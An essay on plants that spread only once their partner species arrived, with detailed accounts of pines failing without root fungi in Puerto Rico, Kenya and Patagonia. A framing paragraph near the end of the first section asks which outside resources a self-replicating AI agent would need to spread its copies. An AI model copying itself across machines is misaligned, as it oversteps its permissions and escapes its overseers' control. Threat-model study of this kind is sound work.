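# Plants that became invasive only after their partner species arrived, and whether self-replicating AI agents would face a similar limit

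## Why an introduced plant may need partners in order to spread

An introduced plant is a species that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, into a region it had not reached by itself. More than 13,000 plant species, at least 3.9% of the world's flora, now sustain their own populations in such regions, according to *Effects of Residence Time, Auto-Fertility and Pollinator Dependence on Reproductive Output*. Most introduced plants die out or stay in the garden or plantation where people put them, and only a small fraction spread across the countryside.

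Ecologists have several explanations for the difference, including how well the climate suits the plant, how many individuals people brought, and whether the insects and diseases that attacked it at home came too. Another is whether the plant has the partner species it needs. Most plants depend to some degree on partners, such as fungi and bacteria in their roots, insects and birds that move their pollen, and animals that carry their seeds. A plant introduced as seed can arrive without any of them. The standard example is pines in the Southern Hemisphere, where early plantations failed because they lacked root fungi. *Invasive legumes can associate with many mutualists of native legumes, but usually do not* reports that the first attempts to establish alfalfa and various pasture plants also failed because partners were missing. It is harder to determine whether a plant could not have spread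 at all without a given partner, or would only have spread more slowly.

### From introduction to invasion

*Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* (Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues, 2000) sets out the stages that most botanists now use, as a series of barriers a plant must cross. A plant is introduced when, with human help, it crosses a major geographical barrier, roughly more than 100 km. Many introduced plants remain casuals, which grow and may occasionally reproduce but die out unless people keep bringing more. A plant is naturalized once it reproduces regularly and sustains itself over many life cycles without human help. It is invasive once it also produces offspring well away from its parents. For plants that spread by seed, that means more than 100 m in less than 50 years; for plants that creep by roots or runners, it means more than 6 m in three years. The offspring must themselves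 reproduce, because most seedlings die and finding a few beyond 100 m is weak evidence of invasion.

Richardson and colleagues admit that their figures are somewhat arbitrary, but the figures help distinguish cases that looser language confuses. For example, many of the eucalypts in Africa and the Americas count as naturalized but not invasive. The definition does not depend on harm. A more recent glossary in Soto and Balzani's *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* keeps the same distinction and defines an invasive population as an established one that has recently spread or is spreading rapidly.

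Old records can be hard to interpret because "naturalized" has been used in different senses. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 157 papers on woody plants and found that 29% used the word to mean invasive, while another 25% used it for any non-native plant. A note that a tree "naturalized" after its fungus arrived could therefore mean that it began to replace itself or that it spread across a whole valley.

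A footnote to their scheme covers species that have separate male and female plants and reproduce only by seed. For these, the 50 years start when both sexes have arrived. A male tree on its own cannot produce seed, so it should not count as a failed invader. By the same reasoning, the 50 years for a fig tree should start when its pollinating wasp arrives, even if the tree arrived much earlier.

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, later combined this scheme with one that zoologists use. The combined framework has separate barriers to survival, reproduction and dispersal, and each kind of partner mainly helps a plant overcome one of them.

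Root microbes help a plant survive. Fungi pass soil nutrients to the roots and take sugar in return, and certain bacteria supply nitrogen. A seedling that needs these microbes stays stunted or dies without them. Pollinators help a plant reproduce. Without them, it can grow and flower all its life and leave little or no seed, so a long-lived tree may look healthy in a park even though few or no young trees will replace it. Seed carriers help a plant spread. Without them, the seed drops under the parent, where crowding, seed-eaters and disease kill more of the young plants than they would farther away. Such a plant may still maintain its population, and count as naturalized, without ever spreading the 100 m needed to count as invasive.

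Root microbes matter again later because, as Blackburn and colleagues point out, a spreading population has to establish itself anew at each site. A plantation tree may have fungi that came in its nursery soil, while its seedlings outside the plantation have none. Unlike a bee, which can fly to the new site, a fungus has to be in the soil there already or be carried in by wind, water or an animal.

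Some plants need fewer partners to spread. A species that creeps by underground stems, for example, can pass the 6 m mark without a pollinator or seed carrier.

### Kinds of partnership

Biologists call a partnership a mutualism when both sides gain from it on balance, and call each side a mutualist. That balance can vary. *The emerging science of linked plant–fungal invasions* (Dickie, Bufford and colleagues, 2017) treats helpful and disease-causing fungi as two ends of a continuum, with many species in between.

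How much a plant loses without its partner depends first on whether it can manage alone. Plants in an obligate partnership, such as pines with their root fungi, cannot. In a facultative partnership, the plant benefits from its partner but can do without it. The tree tobacco, *Nicotiana glauca*, relies on hummingbirds for pollination in its native range. *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) reports that the plant has switched to pollinating itself in introduced regions that have no specialized bird pollinators.

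The loss also depends on how many kinds of partner the plant can use. The legume *Mimosa hamata* is a specialist that partners only with particular rhizobia, the bacteria that live in the root nodules of legumes and supply nitrogen. The foxglove is a generalist. Bumblebees pollinate it in its native range, while both bees and hummingbirds pollinate it in the American tropics, where it arrived around the 1850s.

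Obligate and specialized dependence are different, though people often confuse them. A plant that needs insects to set seed but accepts almost any insect will rarely lack a pollinator. A specialized but facultative plant loses some growth or seed without its partner, but it can still grow and reproduce. The plants at real risk are both obligate and specialized, and are introduced to a region where their partner does not live. Dickie and colleagues also consider how much the plant benefits from its partner, which matters in intermediate cases. A seedling that survives without its fungus but grows very slowly may have little chance once grass shades it.

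A plant's dependence on fungi is hard to measure. Databases class a plant as facultative if botanists have found its roots both with and without fungi. A species examined only once cannot qualify, so common, well-studied species are more likely to be classed this way. Dickie and colleagues therefore urge caution about an analysis by Menzel and colleagues, which suggested that facultative species are the most widespread of Europe's introduced plants.

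### Four ways around a missing partner

Nuñez and Dickie (2014), in *Invasive belowground mutualists of woody plants*, list four ways a plant can become invasive without being limited by a lack of partners. Their list concerns root microbes, but it also applies to pollinators and seed carriers.

- **It can need no partner.** Most plants of the cabbage family, for instance, form no partnership with root fungi. Others become independent after they arrive. The beach daisy *Arctotheca populifolia*, from South Africa, adapted to reproduce asexually within 200 years of reaching Australia, according to Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2024), in *Introduced species shed friends as well as enemies*.
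- **It can use a partner that already lives in both regions.** The hawkmoth that pollinates the lily *Lilium formosanum* has a range that takes in the plant's old home and its new one.
- **It can form a new partnership with a local species,** as the foxglove did with hummingbirds.
- **It can spread together with a partner from its home range.** The two may travel as one, like the grasses that carry a fungus inside their seed, which *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* describes. They may also arrive at quite different times.

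How an introduced plant gets its partners depends a good deal on the kind of partner. Nuñez and Dickie found that nitrogen-fixing plants and trees with ectomycorrhizal fungi, the kind that sheathe the fine roots of pines, commonly spread together with their partners. Plants with arbuscular fungi, the most widespread kind of root fungus, tend to partner with fungal species that occur worldwide or with species that are new to them.

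Of the four, joint spread most naturally produces a plant that spreads little for years and then rapidly once its partner arrives. Dickie and colleagues add a mixed case, in which plant and partner are both newcomers but from different parts of the world. This could produce the same delay (ecologists speak of "invasional meltdown" when invaders help one another). But a plant that slowly evolves to pollinate itself would also spread rapidly after a long delay, without any new partner arriving.

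*Putative linkages between below- and aboveground mutualisms during alien plant invasions* states that plants that need no partner are more likely to naturalize and invade. The evidence for this is fairly good for pollination. Xirocostas and colleagues cite a global study by Razanajatovo and colleagues, in which self-pollinating plants were more likely to establish in new regions.

The evidence for root fungi is much more mixed. Cazzaniga, Lauber and van den Hoogen (2026), in *Mycorrhizal strategy of non-native plants varies with biome and disturbance*, compared native and non-native species within 440,788 vegetation plots. Worldwide, the non-native species were more likely than the natives to have root fungi, but in most grasslands and drylands they were less likely to. In tropical grasslands and shrublands, for example, plants without root fungi made up an estimated 17.8% of the non-native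 species and 9.0% of the natives. Facultative species, which can grow with or without the fungi, were consistently scarcer among non-natives than among natives, even though that flexibility ought to help them. The plot data show where plants grow but not why, so missing fungi are only one possible reason for the grassland result. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest another, that phosphorus from human sources may leave plants with little need for a fungus they have to supply with sugar.

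### Most plants find partners, and a few groups do not

*Plant invasions* (Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues, 2000), the main review of the subject, concluded that most introduced plants find the partners they need. Generalist insects and birds pollinate most of them well enough. Plants whose seeds are spread by birds and mammals rarely lack a carrier, because one-to-one pairings between a plant and a seed-carrying vertebrate are extremely rare. Arbuscular fungi live with so many plant species that they neither help nor hinder most invasions, except perhaps on remote islands such as the Galápagos, where these fungi are scarce.

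The exceptions included figs and orchids among the pollinated plants, and many ectomycorrhizal plants, above all pines in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, for which a lack of fungi had been a major barrier. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria were widespread for many hosts, but people had also introduced them on purpose in many places, and some of the world's worst invasive plants spread only after their microbial partners had arrived. According to the review, newly introduced plants become less likely to lack partners as generalist pollinators, fruit-eating animals and microbes with wide host ranges accumulate in a region.

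Even a common partner can be missing locally. According to *On the role of mutualisms in plant biogeography*, the poor state of the arbuscular fungi in badly degraded prairie holds back the return of native plants that depend heavily on them.

Moles and colleagues dispute the review's general conclusion. They pooled studies that had measured the same plant in the same way in its native and introduced ranges. Plants had 1.9 times as many partner species in their native range (based on eight plant species) and 2.3 times as many interactions with partners per unit of time (based on nine). The data covered only pollination and seed dispersal, because comparable field counts for root microbes did not exist.

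To study pollination, Xirocostas and colleagues then watched the flowers of ten European herbs at nine sites in Europe and Australia, 15 minutes at a time. They recorded 2.6 times as many visits in Europe as in Australia. They saw six kinds of visitor on bird's-foot trefoil in Europe and none in Australia.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a plant can lose half its partners and still have plenty. Every plant in both studies had already established itself abroad, so either the reduced service was evidently enough for that or the plant had some way to compensate. Xirocostas and colleagues counted visits but did not measure pollen or seed, and they acknowledge that visits may not have fallen far enough to cut seed production.

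The same selection also leaves out failures, because a species that died out for lack of a partner left no population to study. About 60% of introduced species fail to establish, according to Moles and colleagues, who leave it to future research to estimate how many of those failures are due to a missing partner. The conclusion that most plants find partners is therefore well supported for plants that survived long enough for botanists to study them, but closer to a guess for the rest.

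### When to call a partner a precondition

Four pieces of evidence, taken together, justify calling a partner a precondition of spread:

1. The plant failed before the partner came, though it had a fair chance to succeed.
2. It spread after the partner came.
3. Adding the partner by experiment restores growth or seed in plants that lack it.
4. Someone has checked the rival explanations.

Failure followed by spread is, on its own, weak evidence that a plant was missing a partner, because it has many possible causes. Blackburn and colleagues note that a species may fail at a place and then succeed there on a later introduction, as starlings did in New York. A small founding group can die out by chance, and a larger introduction may be enough to succeed. Many introduced species also go through a lag phase between establishing and increasing rapidly, and Moles and colleagues name missing partners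 as one of several possible causes.

Moles and colleagues cite an experiment on the legume *Medicago polymorpha* in which shoot growth fell steeply without the rhizobium *Ensifer medicae*. This shows that the partner matters to the plant. But a stunted plant may still set some seed, so poor growth in a pot does not prove that the species would have failed to spread in the field without its partner.

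Himalayan balsam has invaded Britain even though some populations produce far fewer seeds than others. The number of seeds per fruit, and of fruits per plant, can vary tenfold between populations. It is uncertain whether poor pollination is the cause, but if so, it has slowed the plant's spread without stopping it.

Testing the rival explanations means looking at how many plants people brought, whether the climate suited them, what ate them, and whether the plant had changed in the meantime. The most useful comparison is between places with the partner and similar places without it, for the same species at the same stage of invasion. Blackburn and colleagues insist on matching the stage. Trees that died as seedlings in one country and trees that flowered but set no seed in another failed at different barriers, and grouping them together would obscure both causes.

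Whether a plant needs a partner depends on the place and the stage of invasion. A plant may naturalize without a bird to carry its seed but need one to become invasive. Several species may also be able to fill the same role. If any of a dozen fungi would serve, the plant needs only one of them, and the arrival of a particular fungus matters only where the other eleven are absent.

A similar question arises about software that could copy itself, such as an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has them can run a copy on suitable hardware. Its scaffold is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy would rely on things that other people make and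 run, starting with the machine. The question is which of these it would need in order to spread, and which would only help it spread faster.

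## Pines that failed until their root fungi arrived

Pines are the best-documented case of a plant held back by a missing partner, because foresters wanted them to grow and recorded the failures. Pines are native almost entirely to the Northern Hemisphere, but foresters planted them for timber across much of the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. In many places the seedlings died or stayed stunted, and planters tried a series of remedies before they learned that the roots lacked a fungus.

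### How a root and a fungus join

A root and such a fungus together form an organ called an ectomycorrhiza. It begins when a fungal thread, growing from a spore or from the roots of an older tree nearby, reaches one of the seedling's short side roots. The threads multiply over the root tip until they cover it in a dense sheath. Some then grow inward between the cells of the root's outer layers, without entering them, and form a continuous mesh called the Hartig net. Others grow out from the sheath into the soil.

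The tree passes sugar to the fungus across the net, and the fungus passes back water and nutrients, mainly phosphorus and nitrogen. Phosphorus hardly moves through soil, so a root without fungi soon uses up the little around it. Fungal threads are much thinner than roots and reach far more soil for the same amount of sugar. The fungi can also use complex nitrogen compounds in dead plant matter better than the tree can, according to *Afforestation of treeless areas*, a late-1960s survey by Peitsa Mikola, a forest scientist at the University of Helsinki. Mikola had toured 22 countries for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to find out how foresters dealt with these fungi.

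A pine seed holds enough food for the first weeks of growth. After that, the seedling depends on what its roots gather, and in poor soil, roots without fungi gather too little. Nursery workers in the tropics told Mikola that slash pine and Caribbean pine seedlings often turned yellow a few weeks after germination, then became green again. The recovery coincided with the first ectomycorrhizas. In a new nursery in Tanzania where nobody had added fungi, the fungi reached a few spots by chance, and patches of green, fast-growing seedlings spread outward from those spots.

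The same thing can happen where the tree is native. *Mycorrhizal Deficiency* describes a nursery at Canby, Oregon, where the staff fumigated the soil to kill weeds and root diseases. The Douglas fir seedlings from their 1962 sowing grew slowly and turned yellow. Climate is very unlikely to be the cause, since Douglas fir is native to the region, but fumigation kills much else in the soil besides root fungi.

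Seedlings without fungi often die of drought. Mikola thought that the fungi help most by improving water uptake, and that a seedling planted out without them could not survive its first long dry season. In a moist climate, a seedling lives longer and has more time to pick up a fungus from the air or soil. Researchers can keep pines alive without fungi under experimental conditions. Pines therefore need the fungi to survive in the field, but how quickly a seedling dies without them depends on the soil and weather.

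### Why local fungi seldom serve pines

Some southern soils have few ectomycorrhizal fungi of any kind. Only about 2% of land plants form ectomycorrhizas, according to Dickie and Smaill's *The role of mycorrhizal fungi in plant invasions*, so a grassland may contain no plant that could keep such fungi alive. Southern beech and eucalypt forests do have ectomycorrhizal fungi, but those fungi evolved with trees other than pines. Some ectomycorrhizal fungi can colonize only one group of hosts, such as alders or birches, and a fungus can help a pine only if it can build a sheath and net on the pine's roots.

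Sources differ on how incompatible local fungi are with introduced pines. According to *Tree invasions and biosecurity*, none of the many local fungi in the Southern Hemisphere could serve as partners for the planted pines. *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* is more cautious and describes fungi from outside the pine family's range as "often incompatible" with the family. *Dispersal of ectomycorrhizal fungi by mammals and its implications for Pinaceae invasion* (2012) reports that invasive pines in New Zealand and Argentina have a few native fungi on their roots.

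The cautious version fits the evidence better. Mikola noted that most ectomycorrhizal fungi can live with several kinds of tree. One species, *Cenococcum graniforme*, partners with 25 genera, including southern beeches and eucalypts. Soils under eucalypts in South Australia contain native fungi that can colonize radiata pine, though perhaps only sparsely. *Mycorrhizal co-invasion and novel interactions depend on neighborhood context* (Moeller, Dickie and colleagues) found that in New Zealand, the fungi an introduced tree takes up depend on which trees grow near it. In the Patagonian soils they tested, Policelli, García and colleagues (2020) found only one fungus shared by native and introduced trees.

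Mikola suspected that a newly introduced pine might begin with local fungi and that better-suited pine fungi would later displace them. If so, a mature plantation would contain almost nothing but foreign fungi, even if native ones had kept the seedlings alive. Lists of the mushrooms under old pines therefore cannot prove that native fungi were useless.

### The failed plantings

Kenya received its first radiata pines in 1902. The seedlings were scrubby and barely survived the nursery, according to *Management of ectomycorrhizal symbionts associated to useful exotic tree species* (2010), a review of tree planting in tropical Africa. In 1910 the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew suggested importing soil from beneath old pine plantations in South Africa. The imported soil solved the problem, and foresters in Tanzania, Uganda, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Malawi later adopted the method.

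The failures in Puerto Rico lasted longer and are better documented. The island has more than 500 native tree species but no native pine. The US Forest Service began trying to introduce pines in 1932, and over the next two decades it ran 93 studies with 27 kinds of pine from the Americas, Europe and Asia. Briscoe (1959), in *Early Results of Mycorrhizal Inoculation of Pine in Puerto Rico*, lists what the foresters varied. They planted on heavy clay and light sand, on waterlogged and dry ground, from below 100 m to above 1,000 m, and in deep shade and full sun. They tried bare-root and container planting, with and without weeding, and several fertilizers, including a complete one. Some treatments kept the trees alive longer, but every study failed.

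Foresters had treated some nursery seedlings with fungi in 1950. These grew outstandingly well in the nursery, but they too died after they were planted out. Briscoe blamed the deaths on poor handling in the field. In 1955, encouraged by successful inoculation in Trinidad, the foresters began serious work with the fungi.

Their most informative trial used slash pines that had been in the field for two years. For inoculum, the foresters collected soil and half-decayed litter from under pines in North Carolina. They dug out the soil within a foot of the stem of each of 20 seedlings, to a depth of four inches, mixed in a double handful of inoculum and put the soil back. Another 22 seedlings received no inoculum. For about half of these, they dug out and replaced the soil in the same way to check whether the digging itself made a difference.

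By October 1959, four years later, 85% of the inoculated seedlings (17 of 20) were alive, compared with 36% of the others (8 of 22), a gap that chance would rarely produce. The surviving inoculated trees had grown more than 13 times as much as the surviving untreated ones. Digging did not explain the growth, since untreated trees in disturbed soil were only 20% taller than in 1955, while those in undisturbed soil were 70% taller.

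The trial had no control treated with sterilized forest litter. Litter contains nutrients and many other microbes, so Briscoe could not attribute the whole effect to the fungi. But a double handful of litter supplies few nutrients for four years of growth, and the earlier trials with complete fertilizer had failed.

The eight untreated survivors had lived for about six years after planting, so a pine that lacks its fungi does not always die within a year or two. Briscoe does not report whether any of them had picked up a fungus by then. They had hardly grown, though, and a pine that stays knee-high for years is unlikely to produce the seed it needs to spread.

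In two further trials, the foresters brought in the fungi by easier methods. In 1958 they flew in year-old slash and loblolly pines from Mississippi and planted them at seven places. In weeded plantations, 45% to 90% survived, depending on species and soil, and nearly all the survivors had ectomycorrhizas three months after planting. In 1959 they added soil from under Virginia pines in Maryland to a nursery bed of Caribbean pine, and almost 98% of the potted seedlings survived the first period after planting out. Neither trial had an untreated group for comparison. Still, after more than twenty years of failure, Puerto Rico had healthy young pines at twenty sites.

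### The plantings that did not fail

Mikola reports that foresters in some countries, including South Africa and Chile, grew pines on a large scale without noticing a shortage of fungi. In what is now Zimbabwe, pines had been growing since 1900, and several plantations were already thriving by 1928, when people there first recognized the value of inoculation.

Pines failed in some Western Australian nurseries but grew elsewhere in the state. S. L. Kessell, a forester there, published a paper in 1927 on the dependence of certain pines on what the title called "a biological soil factor". Mikola points out that Kessell's first inoculum came from an old nursery or from under an existing shelterbelt of pines. Those earlier pines had apparently grown without anyone inoculating them, and the fungi that the failing nurseries needed were already nearby.

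Mikola thought that these pines had fungi too, because the fungi were there whenever someone examined the roots of a successful plantation that nobody had inoculated. Settlers most likely brought them by accident. European colonists carried living oaks and pines in pots to South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Latin America, in some cases two or three hundred years ago, when no quarantine rules stopped them. A radiata pine growing in New Zealand by 1859 had come from Australia as a seedling, and Dickie and Smaill suggest that the Australian trees may have come from seedlings raised in Britain. Each move probably brought soil and fungi with the roots. Spores may also have travelled on seed, though Mikola knew of no definite proof.

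This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with old records, because any failed plantation can be explained by missing fungi and any successful one by fungi that arrived unnoticed. The most convincing cases come from places where the fungi were least likely to arrive unnoticed. Mikola noticed that the clearest failures were on remote islands such as Fiji, Puerto Rico and Trinidad, where fewer spores arrive by wind or by accident.

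Mikola found that cypress plantations had succeeded without inoculation in many of the countries where pines were dying. Cypresses partner with arbuscular fungi, which are widespread. Bad nursery practice would probably have harmed both trees, so the cypresses' success is further evidence that the pines lacked their fungi. Mikola also warned that scientists publish successes more readily than failures, so inoculation probably failed more often than the literature suggests.

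### How foresters spread the cure

Once foresters knew that the pines lacked root fungi, they moved the fungi in bulk. The usual method was to take soil from under healthy pines, spread a layer one or two centimetres thick over a nursery bed and mix it in. East African nurseries used potting soil containing 10% to 20% pine soil. In Indonesia, growers planted fungi-bearing "mother trees" one metre apart in the nursery beds and set young seedlings around them. Within two years the whole bed had enough fungi that the mother trees were no longer needed. Western Australian foresters crushed large numbers of fungal fruiting bodies into nursery soil in the 1920s. In Argentina, fungi were later grown in a laboratory and posted to new nurseries, where twenty flasks could treat 500 square metres.

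Getting the first batch of fungi into a country was often the hard part. Mikola quotes one forester's estimate that nine in ten shipments failed if they took more than eight days. Quarantine rules usually banned unsterilized soil, so people sometimes imported it illegally, which is one reason the records are poor. After that, the fungi could easily spread to new nurseries in the soil on tools, car tyres and shoes. By the time of Mikola's survey, inoculation had become unnecessary in much of southern and eastern Africa, Latin America, Australia and New Zealand, because the soils around the older plantations already held the fungi.

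Dickie and Smaill trace how foresters in New Zealand, by supplying trees with root fungi, also helped the trees to invade. In 1939 a forest ranger, R. J. Lawrence, suspected that Douglas firs near Nelson were ailing because the local nurseries lacked the right fungi. Lawrence spread litter from a thriving stand at Hanmer Springs under the sick trees. In a larger trial in Otago in the 1950s, whether a tree grew well depended on which nursery had raised it. After foresters added forest litter to one of the poor nurseries, its later seedlings had the fungi and did well. Government researchers were still promoting inoculation in the 1970s and 1980s.

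Every seedling from a treated nursery then carried fungi to wherever someone planted it, including high-country grassland that had none. Dickie and Smaill conclude that the deliberate spread of fungi "contributed substantially" to the invasions of pine and Douglas fir, and that in many areas a lack of fungi no longer keeps the trees out. The change was uneven, though. According to Davis (1996), an attempt to sow Douglas fir directly into New Zealand grassland had failed, probably for lack of suitable fungi. In a later trial, pine seedlings acquired fungi only here and there, even with plantations a short distance upwind.

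We can't tell from the history how much of the invasion was due to the fungi, because the same foresters were also planting enormous numbers of trees. Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff point out in *Propagule pressure hypothesis not supported by an 80-year experiment* that the first records of invading conifers in the Southern Hemisphere date from about when large-scale planting began, even where people had introduced smaller numbers much earlier. More plantations meant both more fungi in the soil and more windblown seed, so separating their effects requires an experiment.

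### The Isla Victoria experiments

Isla Victoria, an island of about 3,700 hectares in a lake in Argentine Patagonia, is covered mostly in southern beech and a native cypress. In 1925 the authorities opened a forestry station there to find out which foreign trees were worth growing, and foresters planted about 135 species. Many of these species are serious invaders elsewhere. The island later became part of a national park, and most of the plantations still stand.

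Around 2001 Daniel Simberloff and colleagues searched the native forest for escaped trees. They walked strips 10 m wide parallel to the plantations, the first 100 m out and the rest at 100 m intervals, and counted every introduced tree from seedling to adult. Relva and Nuñez (2014) summarize the results in *Factores que facilitan y retrasan la invasión de coníferas exóticas*. The 28.73 hectares surveyed held 1,637 introduced trees, and 92.7% were Douglas fir or common juniper. Most were less than 3 m tall. Few stood as far as 500 m from a plantation, and none stood more than 1 km away. By the usual definition of invasion, Relva and Nuñez saw no clear evidence that the pine family was invading the island on a large scale.

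Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008), in *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, asked whether a shortage of fungi was holding the trees back. They used observations, molecular identification of the fungi, and field and greenhouse experiments. In the greenhouse, they grew seedlings in soil from near the plantations and from far away, with and without added fungal inoculum. Their 2008 conference abstract gives the main results, and a full paper followed in the journal *Ecology* in 2009.

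Seedlings in soil from far from the plantations grew three times as much with inoculum as without it. In pots without inoculum, soil from near the plantations produced four times as many colonized seedlings and five times as many species of fungus as soil from far away. The field results were consistent with those from the greenhouse, as seedlings established more often and grew faster near the plantations.

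The threefold difference in growth is the stronger evidence, because both groups of seedlings grew in the same soil and only the inoculum differed. Soil near a plantation differs from distant soil in many ways besides its fungi. But the fourfold difference does show that the fungi were scarce in distant soil rather than absent, since some seedlings there acquired a fungus without inoculation. Nuñez and colleagues therefore wrote that poor dispersal of the fungi "may be retarding the invasion". That is a weaker claim than the one for Puerto Rico, where untreated pines failed almost everywhere.

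### Other explanations on the same island

Deer seemed a likely alternative explanation, since people had also released red and fallow deer on Isla Victoria. Relva and Nuñez describe a trial in which researchers offered the deer young trees at 38 feeding stations for ten weeks. The deer browsed 80% of the native cypresses but 20% of the Douglas firs, and they ate 25% of the native beech branches but 4% of the ponderosa pine branches. In a second experiment, the researchers fenced deer out of five plots of 400 square metres. After four years, the fenced and open plots had similar numbers of young Douglas firs and native cypresses, but in the open plots the native trees grew much more slowly than the foreign ones. The deer therefore seem to give the introduced trees an advantage. Deer and wild boar also carry the fungi's spores, which may help these trees too.

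The number of trees planted explains little either. Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff compared good planting records for 18 species with the survey of escaped trees. The numbers of seedlings planted, areas planted and years of planting did not significantly predict how many trees had escaped, and the best of the three accounted for only 16% of the variation. This was a weak test, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because only two species had spread in any numbers and invasion may need far larger plantings than the island ever had. It also compared species with one another, so it did not test whether trees thin out with distance simply because less seed lands there.

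The fungal explanation also fails to account for some differences between species. Juniper's success fits, because juniper belongs to the cypress family and does not need ectomycorrhizal fungi. But Douglas fir needs them as much as any pine does, and it is the most common of the pine relatives that have escaped. The survey never found giant sequoia outside its plantation, even though it does not need the fungi. Scots pine, the most heavily planted species with about 67,900 trees, rarely establishes because an introduced sap-sucking insect severely damages it.

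Seed-eating animals are the most serious rival explanation. Nuñez, Simberloff and Relva (2007), in *Biotic resistance by seed predators could halt plant invasions*, found that native rodents and birds on the island preferred the seeds of foreign trees to native ones, probably because the foreign seeds are bigger. The animals also ate more of the foreign seeds far from the plantations than close by. The animals and the fungi would therefore each produce the same pattern, with young trees near the plantations and few beyond.

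Moyano, Chiuffo and colleagues (2019) tested both factors at once in *The interplay between propagule pressure, seed predation and ectomycorrhizal fungi*, though on the nearby mainland steppe and with ponderosa pine. They glued 2,013 seeds to wooden sticks at seven distances from a plantation, up to 200 m, and counted the seeds left after 30 days. Animals had taken about 95% of the seeds outside the plantation. In some plots 100 m or more away, they put out up to ten times as many seeds as would naturally land there, and animals still ate nearly all of them.

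Moyano and colleagues also grew seedlings for six months in sterile soil mixed with a little soil from each distance. The share of root tips with fungi fell from about 90% with soil from the plantation edge to about 40% with soil from 200 m away, but the seedlings grew and survived equally well. They concluded that fungi were probably not limiting the pine at that scale. However, the seedlings had as much water as they needed, so if Mikola was right that the fungi matter most in the first dry season, the experiment would have missed much of their benefit.

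None of these studies estimates how much each cause contributed to the island's pattern. In *Multiple hypotheses explain Pinaceae invasion on Isla Victoria, Argentina*, Nuñez (2011) considered the results together and identified seed predation and the lack of fungi as possible obstacles, but did not rank them. As a rough comparison, if every seedling without fungi died, the fourfold difference in colonization would cut the number of young trees far from the plantations to about a quarter. On the steppe, seed fall (estimated by Moyano and colleagues from published data) dropped fiftyfold over the first 200 m, and the share of seeds that escaped the animals dropped eightfold, from roughly 40% to about 5%.

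Those figures come from one species in a different habitat, so they may not apply to the island. Seed fall does not seem to explain everything either. *How are monospecific stands of invasive trees formed?* describes a dense stand of Douglas fir in a Patagonian beech forest that ends abruptly about 100 m from the planted trees, although seed fall declines gradually. Still, the shortage of fungi probably contributes less than seed fall and seed-eaters to the thinning of pines with distance, unless drought on the island kills far more uncolonized seedlings than the pot experiments could reveal. The shortage explains almost nothing about why Douglas fir escaped when most of its relatives did not.

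## How the pines' fungi spread and how few are enough

Pine seeds travel mostly on the wind. The fungi that pines need travel separately as spores, on the wind or inside animals, and can land in a different place or year. So a seed that lands far from the plantation can grow into a tree only if a suitable fungus is already in the soil or arrives before the seedling dies.

Seedlings inside a pine stand rarely lack fungal partners, because fungal threads from the roots of older trees soon reach them. Seedlings beyond the stand have no such threads nearby, so their partnerships have to start from spores. But Policelli, Bruns and colleagues (2019), in *Suilloid fungi as global drivers of pine invasions*, report that the spores of most ectomycorrhizal species do not readily germinate and colonize seedlings in the laboratory, the greenhouse or the field.

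Most spores also land very near the mushroom. In one field study that Policelli and colleagues cite, 95% fell within a metre of the cap. A single spore that travels far may not help a seedling, because in most species the threads from two spores of compatible mating types must fuse before the fungus can form a working partnership. Where spores are sparse, halving their number cuts the chance of such a pair to roughly a quarter of what it was. Some species produce spores with two nuclei, which need no mate.

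### One fungus on most of the distant trees

Native pine forests can contain several hundred species of ectomycorrhizal fungi. Hayward, Horton and colleagues (2015), in *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion*, asked whether an invasion needs a minimum number of these species. They worked near Coyhaique in Chilean Patagonia, where lodgepole pine was spreading across dry grassland from a plantation established around 1981. As far as they could tell, nobody had deliberately added fungi in that region. The fungi may have arrived accidentally on seeds or seedlings, or spread from places where people had inoculated their trees.

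The researchers took roots from 25 trees inside the plantation and 79 outside it, along two lines that ran downwind for about 800 m. They collected about 20 cm of fine root from each tree, half from each side of the trunk, and identified the fungi by their DNA. They got usable DNA from 71 of the 104 trees and found only four fungi. Beyond 250 m, the great majority of trees had just one, *Suillus luteus*, a European mushroom. Outside the plantation, only the five trees nearest the edge lacked it, all within 65 m. Two of the other fungi never appeared beyond 400 m, and the third appeared far out only on two neighbouring trees.

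Four is probably the right total for the site, because further sampling had stopped turning up new species. The result for each tree is less certain. A third of the trees gave no DNA, apparently because many of their sampled roots were dead or dying, and the researchers would have missed any fungus that grew only on roots they did not dig up.

A survey of living trees also leaves out the seedlings that died. If 99 of every 100 seedlings 500 m from the plantation had died for lack of a fungus, the survivors would look the same as if none had died. The survey therefore cannot show how much a shortage of *S. luteus* slowed the pines. It cannot show which fungus reached a tree first either, although Hayward and colleagues think it was probably *S. luteus* for most of the distant trees.

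It is also unclear whether the outlying trees will produce seed. Young pines grew as far as 3 km from the plantation but had not begun to reproduce. Hayward and colleagues say only that most trees far from the plantation "may be capable" of reaching reproductive age without a second fungus. By the usual definition, a plant is invasive only once its offspring reproduce. The study is good evidence that one fungus can support a young pine hundreds of metres from the plantation, but weaker evidence that one is enough for the whole life cycle.

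Hynson, Merckx and colleagues (2013), in *Identities and distributions of the co-invading ectomycorrhizal fungal symbionts of exotic pines*, found 18 fungi on pine roots in and around five plantations in Hawaii, which has no native pines and no known native ectomycorrhizal fungi. Trees inside the plantations had an average of 1.7 fungal species each, and trees more than 250 m away had 1.13. At two of the sites, the sampled trees were 8 to 15 m tall, so pines can apparently grow large with very few fungi. The averages are probably too low, though, because only about 28% of the root tips yielded DNA that the researchers could identify as ectomycorrhizal.

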